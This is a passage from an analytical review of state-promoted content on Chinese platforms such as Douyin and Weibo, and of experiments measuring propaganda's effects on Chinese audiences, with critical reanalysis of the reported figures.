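In the 1970s, the pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a related process she called the spiral of silence. People who think they are in a minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, so others who share it fall silent too. For example, 60 of 100 users might dislike a policy and 40 like it. If promoted posts make it seem that most people like the policy, and a third of the critics stop commenting, the discussion is then split 40 to 40, even if the platform stops promoting anything. More critics may then decide they are outnumbered.

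In *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, Huang and Cruz (2022) apply similar reasoning to dissent. Protesting is safer in a crowd, so a citizen who is sure that propaganda hasn't affected her may still stay home if she suspects it has affected her neighbours. A platform could create that suspicion with a view count or a page of approving comments.

Most of these models treat propaganda as a message that the government writes. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, instead model a platform that cannot write or alter posts and only chooses who sees them. Users in the model want to act on their own leanings and the general mood, but also to stay close to what others do. From a post, readers learn something about the mood and about the post's author, which helps them predict how the author will behave. The more people see a post, the more weight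 each reader gives it. The platform raises overall participation by showing posts from keen participants to more people.

This model is probably the closest to mandated promotion on Chinese platforms, since much "positive energy" content comes from ordinary users. But users in the model don't work out the selection rule from what they see. That assumption is reasonable for a personalised feed but less so for a trending list that everybody knows the state supervises.

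### Repetition and feeling

Seeing a claim again from the same source gives a Bayesian no new evidence, but people often rate a statement as truer once they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake that ease for accuracy. Ranking is well suited to repetition because a platform can show the same slogan in many different videos. *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China* (Shen, 2025) describes earlier research in which people resist unwelcome content at first but resist it less as they keep seeing it, especially where alternatives are scarce.

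Soft propaganda may change feelings without changing factual beliefs. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, describe official narratives built into films, songs, video clips and games. A viewer moved by a video of soldiers rescuing flood victims learns almost nothing about how well the government runs the country, but she may feel warmer towards it. She is also less likely to swipe away the video than a speech, so soft content could hold attention better even if it is no more persuasive once seen.

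*Identity Propaganda* (Horz, 2023) studies messages meant to change which group people feel they belong to. A factory worker owed back pay would probably be easier to govern if he thought of himself mainly as Chinese rather than mainly as a worker, even if his opinion of the government's competence stayed the same.

### Taking up the space

Approved content can also help a government by displacing something else, as in Xi's argument for plentiful good content.

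In the worked example, a full mandate leaves the citizen's belief that the government is competent at 0.3, but this can still help an incompetent government. An honest feed would have lowered her belief to 0, so if she would join a protest only once it fell below 0.1, the mandate has kept her at home. A competent government is worse off under the mandate, because an honest feed would have raised her belief to 1. Total promotion therefore makes most sense for rulers who care more about avoiding public anger than about winning enthusiastic support.

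*A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula, with q as the chance that bad news is blocked. If the government blocks 3/7 of the bad news, hearing nothing bad is enough to raise the citizen's belief to 0.5. Propaganda can then consist of constant praise that informs nobody, and the government uses force when bad news does get out. The government has a reason not to block everything, because in the model blocked news doesn't reach it either, and it needs that news to know when force is necessary. In a country like this, citizens could see constant praise and comply without the praise having caused any of their compliance.

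Promoting approved clips can reduce how much unwelcome news a user sees, but the size of the reduction depends on which clips are replaced. Suppose a user watches 100 clips a day, five of which carry unwelcome news. If approved clips take 20 of the 100 places and everything else shrinks in proportion, about four of the news clips remain. Removing most of the news would require far more promotion, or demoting the news as well. A clip of a stranger returning a wallet can displace news as effectively as a lecture on Xi Jinping Thought, and possibly more so, because people are more likely to watch it.

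### Why promotion might backfire

The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in 1966 that people value their freedom to choose, and that they resist when somebody takes it away. Psychologists call this reactance. Shen separates it into an emotional part, such as irritation, and a mental part, in which people think up arguments against the message. A pinned item that users can't remove seems more likely to provoke reactance than a boosted clip they can quickly skip.

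A reader who knows that an item comes from the state, or that the state had it promoted, may give it less weight even if the promotion doesn't irritate her. She may also take the promotion as evidence against the government. Suppose she thinks a competent government would promote itself half the time and an incompetent one 90% of the time. If she starts out believing there is a 0.3 probability that the government is competent, seeing the promotion lowers that probability to about 0.19.

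Cognitive dissonance theory suggests the opposite of reactance. People dislike holding conflicting thoughts, such as "I don't read propaganda" and "I have just read some", and can resolve the conflict by deciding that the article was worth reading. This rationalisation should be strongest among people who would otherwise have avoided the content, who are also the people expected to show the most reactance. Shen ran six survey experiments in China to test which effect is stronger.

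### Telling the theories apart

Most of these theories are compatible with a rise in support for the government, so researchers also need to measure other outcomes and vary whether users know about the promotion. Disclosure should eliminate an effect that depends on users underestimating the slant, but strengthen one that works by signaling the government's power.

| Theory | What should change | What would set it apart |
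|---|---|---|
| Bayesian persuasion | Belief in the government's competence | A feed with occasional bad news persuades; one with none does not |
| Selection neglect | Estimates of how common good outcomes are | The effect survives an explanation of how the feed was selected |
| Signalling | Belief that the state is strong; willingness to dissent | Conspicuous promotion works better than hidden promotion, even when people dislike the content |
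| Known lies | Trust in politicians everywhere, including abroad | Claims that people can see are false still reduce demand for new leaders |
| Conformity | Public behaviour | The effect shrinks when people can act or answer in private |
| Spiral of silence | Estimates of majority opinion, then willingness to speak | Accurate polling figures bring critics back into the discussion |
| Repetition | Perceived truth of the particular claims repeated | Further showings add to the effect with no new information |
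| Emotion | Pride and warmth towards the state | Feelings move while factual beliefs stay put |
| Crowding out | Knowledge of unwelcome news | Harmless entertainment in the same slots works as well as propaganda |
| Reactance | Irritation and counter-arguing; lower support | Adding a skip button weakens the backlash |
| Source discounting | Weight given to promoted items | The same item persuades more under a non-state name |
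| Rationalisation | Ratings of the content as important and worthwhile | People who would have avoided the content move further than those who would have chosen it |

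## What Chinese platforms actually show their users

Chinese rules set no quotas for approved content, so outside researchers have collected trending lists, search results and videos to see how much of it platforms show. Nearly all of their studies are audits, which don't measure what users believe.

### Douyin's trending list

The most detailed count comes from Lu and Pan (2022), in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*. Every hour between 18 March and 17 June 2020, they recorded the topics on Douyin's trending page, which lists fifty at a time. That December, they downloaded the videos attached to each topic, collecting 50,813 videos on 9,946 topics.

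Four coders classified the accounts using their names and verification details. They counted an account as official if it belonged to a Party or government office or to any state-controlled media outlet. Excluding Covid-19 topics, 42.5% of the trending videos came from official accounts, 30.8% from ordinary users, 14.7% from celebrities and 12.0% from non-state media.

Most of the official videos on the trending list came from news organisations rather than government departments. The 665 Party and government accounts averaged 2.8 trending videos each, or about 1,900 in total. The 1,005 accounts of state television, radio and similar outlets averaged 8.4, or about 8,400. On these figures, Party and government offices made around 13% of the official videos, which is between 5% and 6% of the whole list. The state owns most Chinese newspapers and broadcasters, so any Chinese list with plenty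 of news will have a high official share.

Most of the official videos weren't about politics either. Only 33.7% were propaganda, even though Lu and Pan defined it very broadly. Their definition covered anything about the Party or government, even a notice of road closures in Beijing, and anything that disparaged foreign countries, such as an item about American police pushing an old man to the ground. Another 30.0% of the official videos were human-interest stories (one was about the year's biggest supermoon), 14.0% were breaking news, and 10.4% were entertainment. The remaining categories included "positive energy" stories, such as one about a delivery man who rescued six people. These made up 8.1%, and Lu and Pan did not count them as propaganda. Propaganda from official accounts therefore made up about 14% of the trending list, or 18% with the positive-energy stories included.

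In their earlier *Capturing Clicks*, based on three months spent alongside local propaganda staff in four parts of China, Lu and Pan predicted that officials would rely more on clickbait than on non-political content, because posting non-political content could look like shirking. Their findings on Douyin were different. They suggest that a non-political video there, such as one of a supermoon, may build an audience for later propaganda or draw attention away from awkward subjects. It may also make an official outlet harder to take seriously.

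Propaganda may have been scarce on the list only because users disliked it. To check, Lu and Pan looked separately at topics that only official accounts had discussed, assuming that these included the ones Douyin had listed at the government's request. The propaganda share rose to 49.8% for Party and government accounts and 37.4% for broadcasters and similar outlets, both still less than half. But the assumption is questionable. For example, one of these topics was a rise in the price of helmets for electric vehicles, which news outlets could easily have covered without any instruction.

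Douyin opens with a feed of recommended videos, and users have to tap the search button to find the trending list. Lu and Pan also counted each video once, however many people watched it, so the official share of what people watched could be much higher or lower than their 42.5%.

### Who makes the official videos

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media*, started from the official accounts instead of the list. They found more than 21,000 on Douyin (the paper gives both 21,408 and 21,208), then dropped those that posted nothing between June 2020 and June 2021 and those with unclear ties to the state. All their results come from the remaining 18,684 accounts, which posted 5.14 million videos in that period.

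The researchers read the accounts' verification details by hand to work out which body ran each one and at what level of government. Police and other security bodies ran 6,099 accounts, more than state media (4,510) or propaganda departments (2,144). County-level bodies ran 9,509 accounts, and central bodies ran 544.

To check how much local accounts reposted Beijing's content, Lu and colleagues used software to compare videos frame by frame. Only about 10% of local videos matched one from a central account. Central accounts often seemed to copy local ones instead. On the days sampled, 31% of central videos had a local match, and in 55% of those cases a local account had posted first.

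The paper calls this bottom-up flow the predominant pattern, which is true of the matched videos, but it accounts for about 17% of all central videos. When one account posts a clip before another, the second didn't necessarily copy the first, since both could have taken the clip from a bystander. But the method also misses some local originals, because it can credit a video to the centre if another local account reposts it later.

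Central accounts got more likes, comments and shares for videos that had started locally than for their own. Many of the local videos showed ordinary people or public servants behaving well, such as a nine-year-old girl carrying a lost toddler to the police. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that decentralised production makes more engaging propaganda. Part of the advantage probably comes from central editors choosing local clips they can see are already popular, which would still be useful to the state.

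Nearly 49% of the official accounts' videos counted as propaganda, compared with 33.7% in the 2022 paper. The two papers define propaganda differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that propaganda increased. The 2025 paper includes uplifting stories about a "moral society", such as the one about the heroic delivery man, and leaves out government announcements, such as the Beijing road closures. The 2022 paper did the reverse.

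The 2025 paper also compares videos from official and unofficial accounts that trended in the first half of June 2020. Among the unofficial ones, 86.2% were entertainment or sensational stories, 2.4% were nationalist and less than 1% promoted the Party line. Without the official accounts, the trending list would have had very little approved political content. Other creators may have had little interest in making such videos, or may have found that jokes and dancing brought more viewers.

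Lu and colleagues doubt that ranking could get people to watch official content without this supply. If a platform pushed the same official clip to everybody, they argue, many users would swipe past it or spend less time on the app. Thousands of local producers give the algorithm a variety of videos to promote, such as police chases for some users and folk songs for others. On this view, the promotion mandate and the large number of official accounts depend on each other.

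### Places reserved for approved content

On some pages the platform's intervention is obvious because approved content has its own section. Chen, Valdovinos Kaye and Zeng studied one on Douyin, a trending section called "Positive Energy". They went through the app screen by screen to see how its design steers users, then analysed more than 800 videos from the section. They describe the content as "playful patriotism", a lighter style than people usually associate with Party messaging.

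By June 2018, more than 500 government accounts had promoted positive energy on Douyin, and their content had drawn over 1.6 billion views. That total doesn't show how many views came through the special section, or how many were repeat views by the same people. Users had to choose to open the section, so it probably reached fewer reluctant viewers than clips mixed into the main feed.

Search engines can go further and show only official sources. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) examined search on eight platforms available in China, including Baidu, Weibo and Douyin, and found more than 60,000 censorship rules. Some rules block all results, which Citizen Lab calls hard censorship. Under soft censorship, a search returns results only from authorised sources, mostly government sites and state media. For example, people who searched Weibo for "Chinese spy balloon" in 2023 got results only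 from official Chinese sources, according to International Business Times. The page looks like ordinary search results, so users may not realise that anything is missing.

Soft censorship removes competing sources before ranking starts, much as Yandex did with unregistered news outlets in Russia. This has the same effect as promoting official articles as strongly as possible, but the platform doesn't have to change their scores. Companies outside China do this too. In their report, Knockel and colleagues found that Microsoft's Bing had fewer rules than Baidu, but that its political rules were broader and affected more results.

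The rules also change with events. After the former premier Li Keqiang died in October 2023, Citizen Lab's *Li Keqiang* (2023) tracked changes on seven platforms and found that some combinations of search words triggered hard censorship and others soft censorship. These counts don't measure how often people search for the censored terms. A rule about a forgotten scandal might affect a handful of searches a year, while one about a spy balloon might affect millions in a week.

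### Signs of intervention on Weibo

Weibo's hot-search list is supposed to follow public interest. In August 2021 the company published a formula that adds up the searches, discussion and reading a hashtag attracts, then multiplies the total by the rate at which people interact with the hashtag's results page. In *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, Cui and Kertész (2022) looked for signs that something besides popularity affected the order. They saved the list every five minutes from late May to late September 2020, except during the week in June when the regulator suspended it.

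On a list that follows popularity, the number of different hashtags appearing at each rank should change smoothly from one rank to the next. On Weibo it dropped sharply at ranks 8, 16, 28 and 33, because some hashtags had stuck there. Cui and Kertész built a simple simulation in which an operator holds items at chosen ranks, and it produced similar dips.

They then sorted the hashtags that had stayed at these ranks for more than two hours. At ranks 8, 28 and 33, international topics, most of them political, made up a much larger share of these hashtags than at six ordinary ranks. Most of the hashtags that left the list from rank 33 were also about international politics, such as Britain's suspension of its extradition treaty with Hong Kong.

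This is good evidence that somebody intervened, but it doesn't establish that anybody amplified these topics. In the simulation, an anchor makes it harder for a hashtag to rise as well as to fall. Without one, the extradition story might have dropped off the list, or it might have climbed into the top ten.

The method also cannot identify who intervened or why. Cui and Kertész think Weibo is more likely to be responsible than outside bots, because an outsider would find it hard to place hashtags at exact ranks. They also found that the list gained almost no new hashtags between midnight and 7 a.m., a sharper break than users' habits would explain, which suggests that people were running it. Those people could have been following government guidance or acting for commercial reasons. Earlier research that Cui and Kertész cite found that Weibo's editors chose trending topics partly to keep users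 engaged.

How long a topic stays on Weibo's trending list is equally hard to interpret. *Unveiling the making of trending topics on a digital platform* followed 2,386 topics and found that those calling for action or expressing opinions left the list sooner than informational or emotional ones. Nervous editors may have removed them, or users may have lost interest.

### Personal feeds

Personal feeds matter more than public lists on an app like Douyin, but they are harder to audit because every user gets a different one. In *News Diversity Under Algorithms*, Shi and Li (2025) ran simulated users on Douyin to see what news they received. The news covered a wider range of categories than chance would have produced, and the algorithm contributed more to that variety than the users' choices did.

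This is evidence that Douyin doesn't trap people in a single subject, but it isn't much evidence of political variety, since a feed could cover sport, crime, business and diplomacy entirely through state media. There seems to be no comparable public audit of the news app Toutiao, and none of either app that measures how much extra exposure approved content gets in personal feeds.

Audits also go out of date. The main Douyin and Weibo datasets date from 2020 and 2021, before the 2022 rules made promoting state-endorsed values a clear duty. Those rules may since have raised the share of official content. Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* that Douyin and other platforms began changing their algorithms in May 2025, after the regulator criticised feeds that limit the range of information people see.

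### Why a large share doesn't prove a boost

Official videos could make up a large share of Douyin's trending list because the platform boosted them, because there were a lot of them, because their makers knew how to attract clicks, because people wanted to watch them, or for any combination of these reasons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 videos are good enough to trend and that official accounts made 200 of them. Choosing at random would give official accounts 20% of the places. If skilful packaging and real interest make official videos twice as likely to trend as others, their share rises to 33%. If the platform then multiplies their chances by 1.5, their share reaches 43%, about what Lu and Pan observed. But official accounts would get the same 43% with no special appeal and no boost from the platform if they had made 430 of the 1,000 videos.

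There is some evidence for each of the innocent explanations. On supply, Luo and Wang (2025), in *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes*, collected posts from verified government, media and celebrity accounts on Weibo in early 2022. Government and media accounts made up 8% of the accounts but wrote 29% of the posts, averaging about 317 each, compared with 68 for celebrities. A ranking system that treated every post alike would still show users a lot of official material.

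Lu and Pan found that official Douyin videos were brighter than those from any other kind of account and about as short as ordinary users' videos. Earlier research links both features to greater attention. But official videos showed fewer faces, which should have put them at a disadvantage. Demand may also matter, since people who look at a list of current events may simply want news, and in China most news outlets are official.

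Fraudulent accounts, rather than the platform itself, can also distort a list of popular topics. *Artificial Inflation* (2012) tracked Weibo's top keywords for 30 days and found that such accounts had heavily manipulated many of them.

Each explanation needs different data to test it:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Ranking boost | Each video's score before and after special rules or staff adjust it; records of manual placements |
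| Supply | All the videos that could have trended, including those that didn't, by type of account |
| Clickbait technique | The same footage, posted by similar accounts with plain and eye-catching packaging |
| Demand | How long people watch official and other videos when the platform shows them in random positions |
| Fake popularity | Records showing which accounts supplied the likes, searches and views |

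The platforms hold most of the data on what users see, so outside researchers have to rely on test accounts. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) is a good example of this method. It used 68 automated accounts, with a language model imitating users interested in subjects such as climate change and vaccines. It also included a neutral topic, which helps to separate how the recommender treats polarising subjects from ordinary personalisation.

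A similar audit of Douyin could have some accounts watch official news clips and others watch closely matched clips from commercial outlets. If watching official clips led Douyin to recommend more of them, and watching commercial clips had a much weaker effect, it would be more plausible that Douyin boosts official content. Researchers would still need to rule out that Douyin had more official clips to offer.

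### TikTok and American views of China

TikTok is unavailable in mainland China, so the promotion rules that cover Douyin don't apply to it. Critics suspect that ByteDance, which launched both apps, applied the Party's preferences abroad anyway. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (2025), by researchers at Rutgers University and the Network Contagion Research Institute, is the best-known attempt to test this.

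In July 2024 the researchers created 24 accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, all posing as 16-year-old Americans. Each account searched for one of four words: "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" or "Tiananmen". Coders then classified 3,435 of the resulting videos as favourable to the Party's interests, critical of the Party, neutral or irrelevant.

TikTok returned less critical content than either rival for all four words. It generally returned more irrelevant content too, although YouTube returned slightly more for "Tibet" (33% compared with 30.9%). But TikTok did not consistently show more favourable content, and for "Xinjiang" it showed less than both rivals. If ByteDance was manipulating the results, it was mostly hiding criticism, which is different from the promotion that Chinese rules require at home.

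The researchers then asked whether users' tastes could explain the results. On TikTok, critical videos drew nearly four times as many likes and comments as favourable ones, yet the searches returned nearly three times as many favourable videos. Multiplying the two ratios gives a mismatch of a little under 12, compared with between 2.5 and 4 for Instagram and between 2 and 3 for YouTube. TikTok's mismatch is clearly the largest, although search results on the other platforms didn't closely follow likes either.

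This makes suppression more likely but doesn't prove it. The researchers counted likes only on the videos their searches returned, and didn't know how many critical videos people had uploaded to each platform. If activists preferred to post on YouTube, TikTok would have had fewer critical videos to show. If TikTok's search returned only the most popular of those, critical content would also look unusually well liked. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell whether the pattern came from political pressure, ByteDance's own caution or an unintended effect of the platform's design.

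TikTok rejected the institute's findings when an early version appeared in August 2024, arguing that scripted fake accounts don't reflect what real users experience. That objection is fair for personal feeds, which the study didn't examine, but a new user who searched for "Tiananmen" might well have seen similar results. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance keeps just under 20%, and which is due to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Repeating the 2024 searches would show whether the results have changed.

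In the last part of the study, the researchers surveyed 1,214 American adults. People who spent more time on TikTok rated China's human rights record higher. The correlation was 0.33, so time on TikTok accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Time on every other platform in the survey was also associated with higher ratings, and the difference between TikTok and Instagram could have been due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, party and use of other platforms, each step up the scale of TikTok use was associated with a rating about 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale. Heavier TikTok users were also more likely to call China one of the world's most desirable travel destinations.

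People who already think well of China may enjoy TikTok more or worry less about using a Chinese app. Heavy users may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how closely they follow foreign news. Facebook use was also associated with better ratings of China after the same adjustments, though Facebook isn't suspected of promoting Beijing's interests. Some people may rate every country generously. The survey asked about nine other countries, so the researchers could have checked whether heavy TikTok users also rated Iran and North Korea more favorably, but their main analysis covers only China.

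Even if time on TikTok did improve people's opinion of China, the ranking might not be responsible. The survey didn't record what anyone had watched, and few people are likely to spend much time searching for "Xinjiang". Friendly travel videos could have the same effect on a platform that ranked videos fairly. Researchers would have to assign people at random to different versions of the same feed to isolate the effect of ranking, as some have since done with a copy of TikTok.

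## Experiments with state propaganda on Chinese audiences

Official content makes up a good part of China's trending lists. To test its effects on viewers, several teams have shown real state messages to randomly chosen groups of Chinese internet users and compared them with people who saw something else or nothing. Most of these experiments required participants to view a single clip or article, so they provide more evidence about how such content affects beliefs than about how its placement matters or whether people would pay attention to it.

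### A minute of video about a draft law

In September 2023, China's parliament, the National People's Congress, collected public comments for thirty days on proposed changes to a public security law. One new article would let police detain people for five to ten days for wearing clothes or symbols that harmed "the spirit of the Chinese people". Lawyers warned that police could abuse such vague wording. Nearly 100,000 people commented, compared with a few hundred for most draft laws. Meanwhile, videos defending the article spread widely on Douyin.

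Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, ran an experiment with 2,122 people during the comment period. They showed most of them one-minute clips already circulating on Douyin. Nationalist clips defended the article, while critical clips warned about its wording and about unchecked police power. Each kind came in an emotional and a calm version. Another group watched two emotional clips, one from each side, and a control group watched nothing. The researchers removed anything that identified the publishers, to make viewers less likely to take a clip for an official announcement. They then invited everyone to write a comment and promised to submit it anonymously to the parliament's website.

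In the control group, 11.4% wrote a critical comment and 5.6% a supportive one. Nationalist clips lowered the critical share by 4.8 percentage points and raised the supportive share by 4.0. Critical clips raised the critical share by 6.6 points and had no detectable effect on support. The averages hide large differences between versions:

| What people watched | Change in critical comments (points) | Change in supportive comments (points) |
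|---|---|---|
| Emotional nationalist clip | −7.1 | +8.1 |
| Calm nationalist clip | −2.3* | −0.5* |
| Emotional critical clip | +2.0* | −0.6* |
| Calm critical clip | +11.4 | −0.2* |
| Both emotional clips | +0.3* | +0.2* |

*Could easily be due to chance.

There was only one clip of each type, so these differences may have little to do with emotion. One speaker may have been more convincing than another.

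The effects seem large or small depending on the comparison. The nationalist clips stopped about 42% of the people who would otherwise have criticised the law from doing so. But by the persuasion-rate formula, they persuaded only about 4% of those who would not otherwise have written in support to do so, while the critical clips persuaded about 7% of those who would not otherwise have criticised the law to criticise it.

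People who watched clips from both sides commented much like the control group. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the two clips cancelled each other out, but their separate effects don't add up to zero. The emotional critical clip had little effect when people saw it alone. Adding its effects to those of the emotional nationalist clip would predict about 5 fewer critical comments and 7.5 more supportive ones per 100 people, but people who saw both showed neither change. For supportive comments, this difference from the prediction is unlikely to be chance. Hearing an opposing view may have weakened the nationalist clip's effect without making people more critical.

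Few Douyin users are likely to have seen such a balanced pair. The researchers estimated the views of 50 relevant videos on Douyin and its rival Kuaishou from the number of likes. Nationalist videos accounted for about 90% of the roughly 27 million views. If an opposing clip can neutralise a nationalist one, promoting nationalist clips may work better when it also crowds out opposing ones.

The researchers surveyed participants again after six and twelve months and found no remaining effect. Their response rate of 16% combines the two surveys, so only about 8% of the original participants answered each one. Based on the percentages they report, the surveys together reached about 87 people who had seen a nationalist clip and 68 from the control group. A comparison that small has a margin of error of around 12 points, so it would probably have missed the original 4.8-point effect even if none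 of it had faded. The effect probably did fade, since more than 80% no longer remembered what the videos were about, but nobody measured it in the first few weeks, so the study can't show how quickly.

Even a brief effect may be enough for a government that wants to quieten criticism during a thirty-day consultation. Fisman, Li and Miao (2026) noted in a later presentation that the law passed in June 2025 with much of its vague language intact, but the experiment can't show whether the videos contributed to this.

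### What viewers thought other people thought

Fisman and colleagues argue that the clips influenced viewers largely by changing their beliefs about what other people think. They asked participants whether people who proposed changes to the law were unpatriotic, and whether others would think so. On a ten-point scale, the emotional nationalist clip raised participants' own disapproval by about 0.8 and the disapproval they expected from others by about 1.2. The calm version had no effect on the disapproval they expected from others. Viewers of the emotional clip may therefore have kept quiet because they feared disapproval, because they had come to disapprove of critics themselves, or both.

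To separate these explanations, the researchers recruited another 536 people later that month and showed each of them either an emotional or a calm nationalist clip. The researchers then told them how earlier participants had answered, on average, when asked whether critics were unpatriotic: 5.14, slightly below the midpoint of 5.5. In the main experiment, the emotional clip had produced 4.6 points fewer critical comments than the calm one and 8.7 points more supportive comments. In the new group, both differences were close to zero.

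The claim in the paper's abstract that the information "completely erased" the videos' effect is too strong. Everyone in the follow-up watched a nationalist clip, so the researchers could not compare them with people who had watched nothing. Everyone also received the information, so the only uninformed people available for comparison had taken part earlier in the month. In the follow-up, the emotional clip lost its advantage over the calm one, but the change is statistically reliable only for supportive comments.

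An analysis of the main experiment shows a different pattern. When the researchers adjusted for participants' own disapproval of critics and the disapproval they expected from others, the emotional clip's effect on critical comments shrank by 43%, but its effect on supportive comments did not shrink. The follow-up therefore links second-order beliefs mainly to supportive comments, while the main experiment links beliefs about critics mainly to silence. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but a proper test would randomly assign both the clip and the information.

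Fear of punishment could also explain the silence. A list experiment with 312 people who had watched the emotional nationalist clip suggested that a little over 10% thought the government would punish critics, though the true figure could be nearly 20%. Fisman and colleagues conclude that fear was not a major factor. But the nationalist clips' effect amounts to silencing about one person in twenty, so the minority who feared punishment could account for all of it.

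In their work on presumed influence, Huang and Cruz found that propaganda can make Chinese citizens less willing to protest by changing how they think it has influenced other people. This supports the broader idea that beliefs about others matter. But a protester, unlike someone writing an anonymous comment, needs other people to turn up. If expected disapproval also discourages anonymous comments, something other than the danger of acting alone must be the reason, perhaps a habit of avoiding views that seem unwelcome.

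### People who would rather not read it

Shen tested how people respond to propaganda they would not have chosen, in six surveys between 2019 and 2021, each with about 800 participants. One group had to read a propaganda article, a second had to read an ordinary news article, and a third could choose between the two kinds. Everyone then answered questions on topics like trust in the government and national pride, and Shen combined the answers to eight of the questions into an index.

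Nobody can read both articles for the first time, so the experiment can't measure the effect on any one person. But random assignment should put about the same share of "choosers", people who would pick propaganda, in all three groups. Call that share a, and let T, C and S be the average index scores of the propaganda group, the ordinary-news group and the group with a choice. Then:

effect on choosers = (S − C)/a

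effect on avoiders = (T − S)/(1 − a)

The first formula works because only the choosers read different things in group S than in group C. In the second formula, only the avoiders' reading differs.

Across the six surveys, propaganda raised the index by 0.171 on average. The effect was 0.460 for avoiders and −0.054 for choosers, which is close to zero. The average must equal the two effects weighted by the size of each group, so these figures also reveal the share of choosers:

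0.171 = a × (−0.054) + (1 − a) × 0.460

This gives a = 0.289/0.514, or about 56%. The avoiders' effect is about 2.7 times the average, not "more than four times" as the article states. The article also reports 0.460 as a 46% increase, although the index has no natural zero and its points are not percentages.

By the same figures, people who had a choice scored about 0.03 below those who had to read ordinary news. Offering propaganda as an option therefore did not help the government, even though more than half chose it. Douyin's "Positive Energy" section is this kind of option, while an official clip in the main feed is closer to an assigned article. The comparison isn't exact, because Douyin users can swipe past a clip and Shen's participants were supposed to read the article.

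Shen's formulas also assume that having a choice has no effect of its own. This is a serious weakness because, according to the theories behind the study, people react differently when they feel forced, and Shen deliberately created that feeling. If propaganda affected choosers and avoiders equally, but being given a choice lowered everyone's score by about 0.13, the formulas would produce almost exactly the results Shen reports. The average effect of 0.171 doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is more reliable than the contrast between the two groups.

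Shen had predicted that propaganda would work less well on avoiders, so the result was a surprise. It appeared in all six surveys, with different articles, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Avoiders also showed larger increases than choosers in how important they found the issue and how well they felt they understood it. They did not report consistently stronger negative emotions. Shen suggests that they convinced themselves the reading had been worthwhile.

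A simpler possibility is that people who avoid political news had more to learn from the article. Shen found the same pattern among people who followed a lot of political news and people who followed little, which counts against this explanation, though someone can follow the news closely and still know little about a particular story. Attention may also have mattered. In two of the six surveys, people assigned an article answered questions about it more accurately than people who had chosen theirs.

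### Views of policies and views of the government

Experiments have more often found that propaganda wins support for a particular policy than that it improves the government's reputation.

In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022), Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China nationalist videos from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility was still detectable up to a week later. But the videos did not improve viewers' opinions of the government's performance or reduce their stated willingness to protest.

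For their 2022 article *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing*, Jennifer Pan, Zijie Shao and Yiqing Xu ran an experiment on issues where the Chinese government had changed its position. They showed viewers television news segments that presented the same issue in different ways. Viewers moved towards the position their segment supported, whatever their earlier political leanings, and the effect lasted at least 48 hours. People may be easier to persuade on such issues because they have less reason to hold a firm view of a policy than of the government itself.

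The end of China's strict Covid-19 controls in December 2022 was a harder test of propaganda, because official media had spent years defending them. *Twisted tongue* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) surveyed 3,314 people that month. Some read an extract from Xinhua, the state news agency, in favour of reopening. Others read an extract from the previous month defending the controls before reading the one in favour of reopening. Each message had a soft version, which appealed to medical evidence, and a hard version, which was full of slogans and commands. The control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky.

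The reopening messages increased support for reopening, by 0.25 points for the soft version and 0.17 for the hard one, but none of the messages improved people's ratings of how the government had handled the pandemic. People who read the two contradictory soft messages gave ratings 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Being persuaded that the virus had become mild may have led some people to question why the previous month's restrictions had been necessary.

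Hard messages had mixed effects on attitudes toward protest. The contradictory pair made people 0.23 points less willing to join a hypothetical protest against a local lockdown. The hard reopening message alone had no detectable effect on willingness, but it made people more likely to consider such a protest legitimate. If Beijing has ordered the country to reopen, residents can cite that order when they complain about a local official who hasn't followed it. Haifeng Huang's earlier experiments, in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, found a similar trade-off: crude propaganda could discourage dissent while worsening people's opinion of the regime.

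Yang and Zhu compared four kinds of message on four outcomes, so about one of the sixteen comparisons could look significant by chance. The falls in government ratings and in willingness to protest each come from only one of four comparisons. The shift towards reopening is more convincing because both reopening messages produced it. But Yang and Zhu acknowledge that the messages may not have changed anyone's mind. After seeing Xinhua support reopening, people may have felt safer admitting that they already wanted it.

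Shen's surveys are the main exception to this pattern. In them, avoiders' trust in the government and satisfaction with it rose. The choice of articles may explain some of the difference. At least two of Shen's articles dealt with nationalist subjects (American sanctions on Chinese officials and the postponement of elections in Hong Kong), but Mattingly and Yao's videos also dealt with nationalist subjects and did not change opinions of the government's performance.

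### Whether softer content attracts an audience

The people who run official accounts seem to have expected audiences to be more willing to look at soft propaganda. Zhang and Liu classified seven million Weibo posts from 96 state media and government accounts and found that the share carrying "positive energy" rose from no more than 5% in 2009 to about 21% in 2023.

Their experiments, with more than 8,000 people in two waves, suggest that chattier headlines and non-political stories may not have drawn more readers to propaganda. Participants first saw two headlines and chose which article they would rather read, or neither. In one test, 49% chose a serious headline announcing that no counties remained officially poor. When the researchers replaced it with a chattier headline about a helicopter that had spent a year helping to build a road, only 24% chose the new one. Adding a headline about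 a meteor shower drew readers away from the propaganda without attracting people who would otherwise have read nothing.

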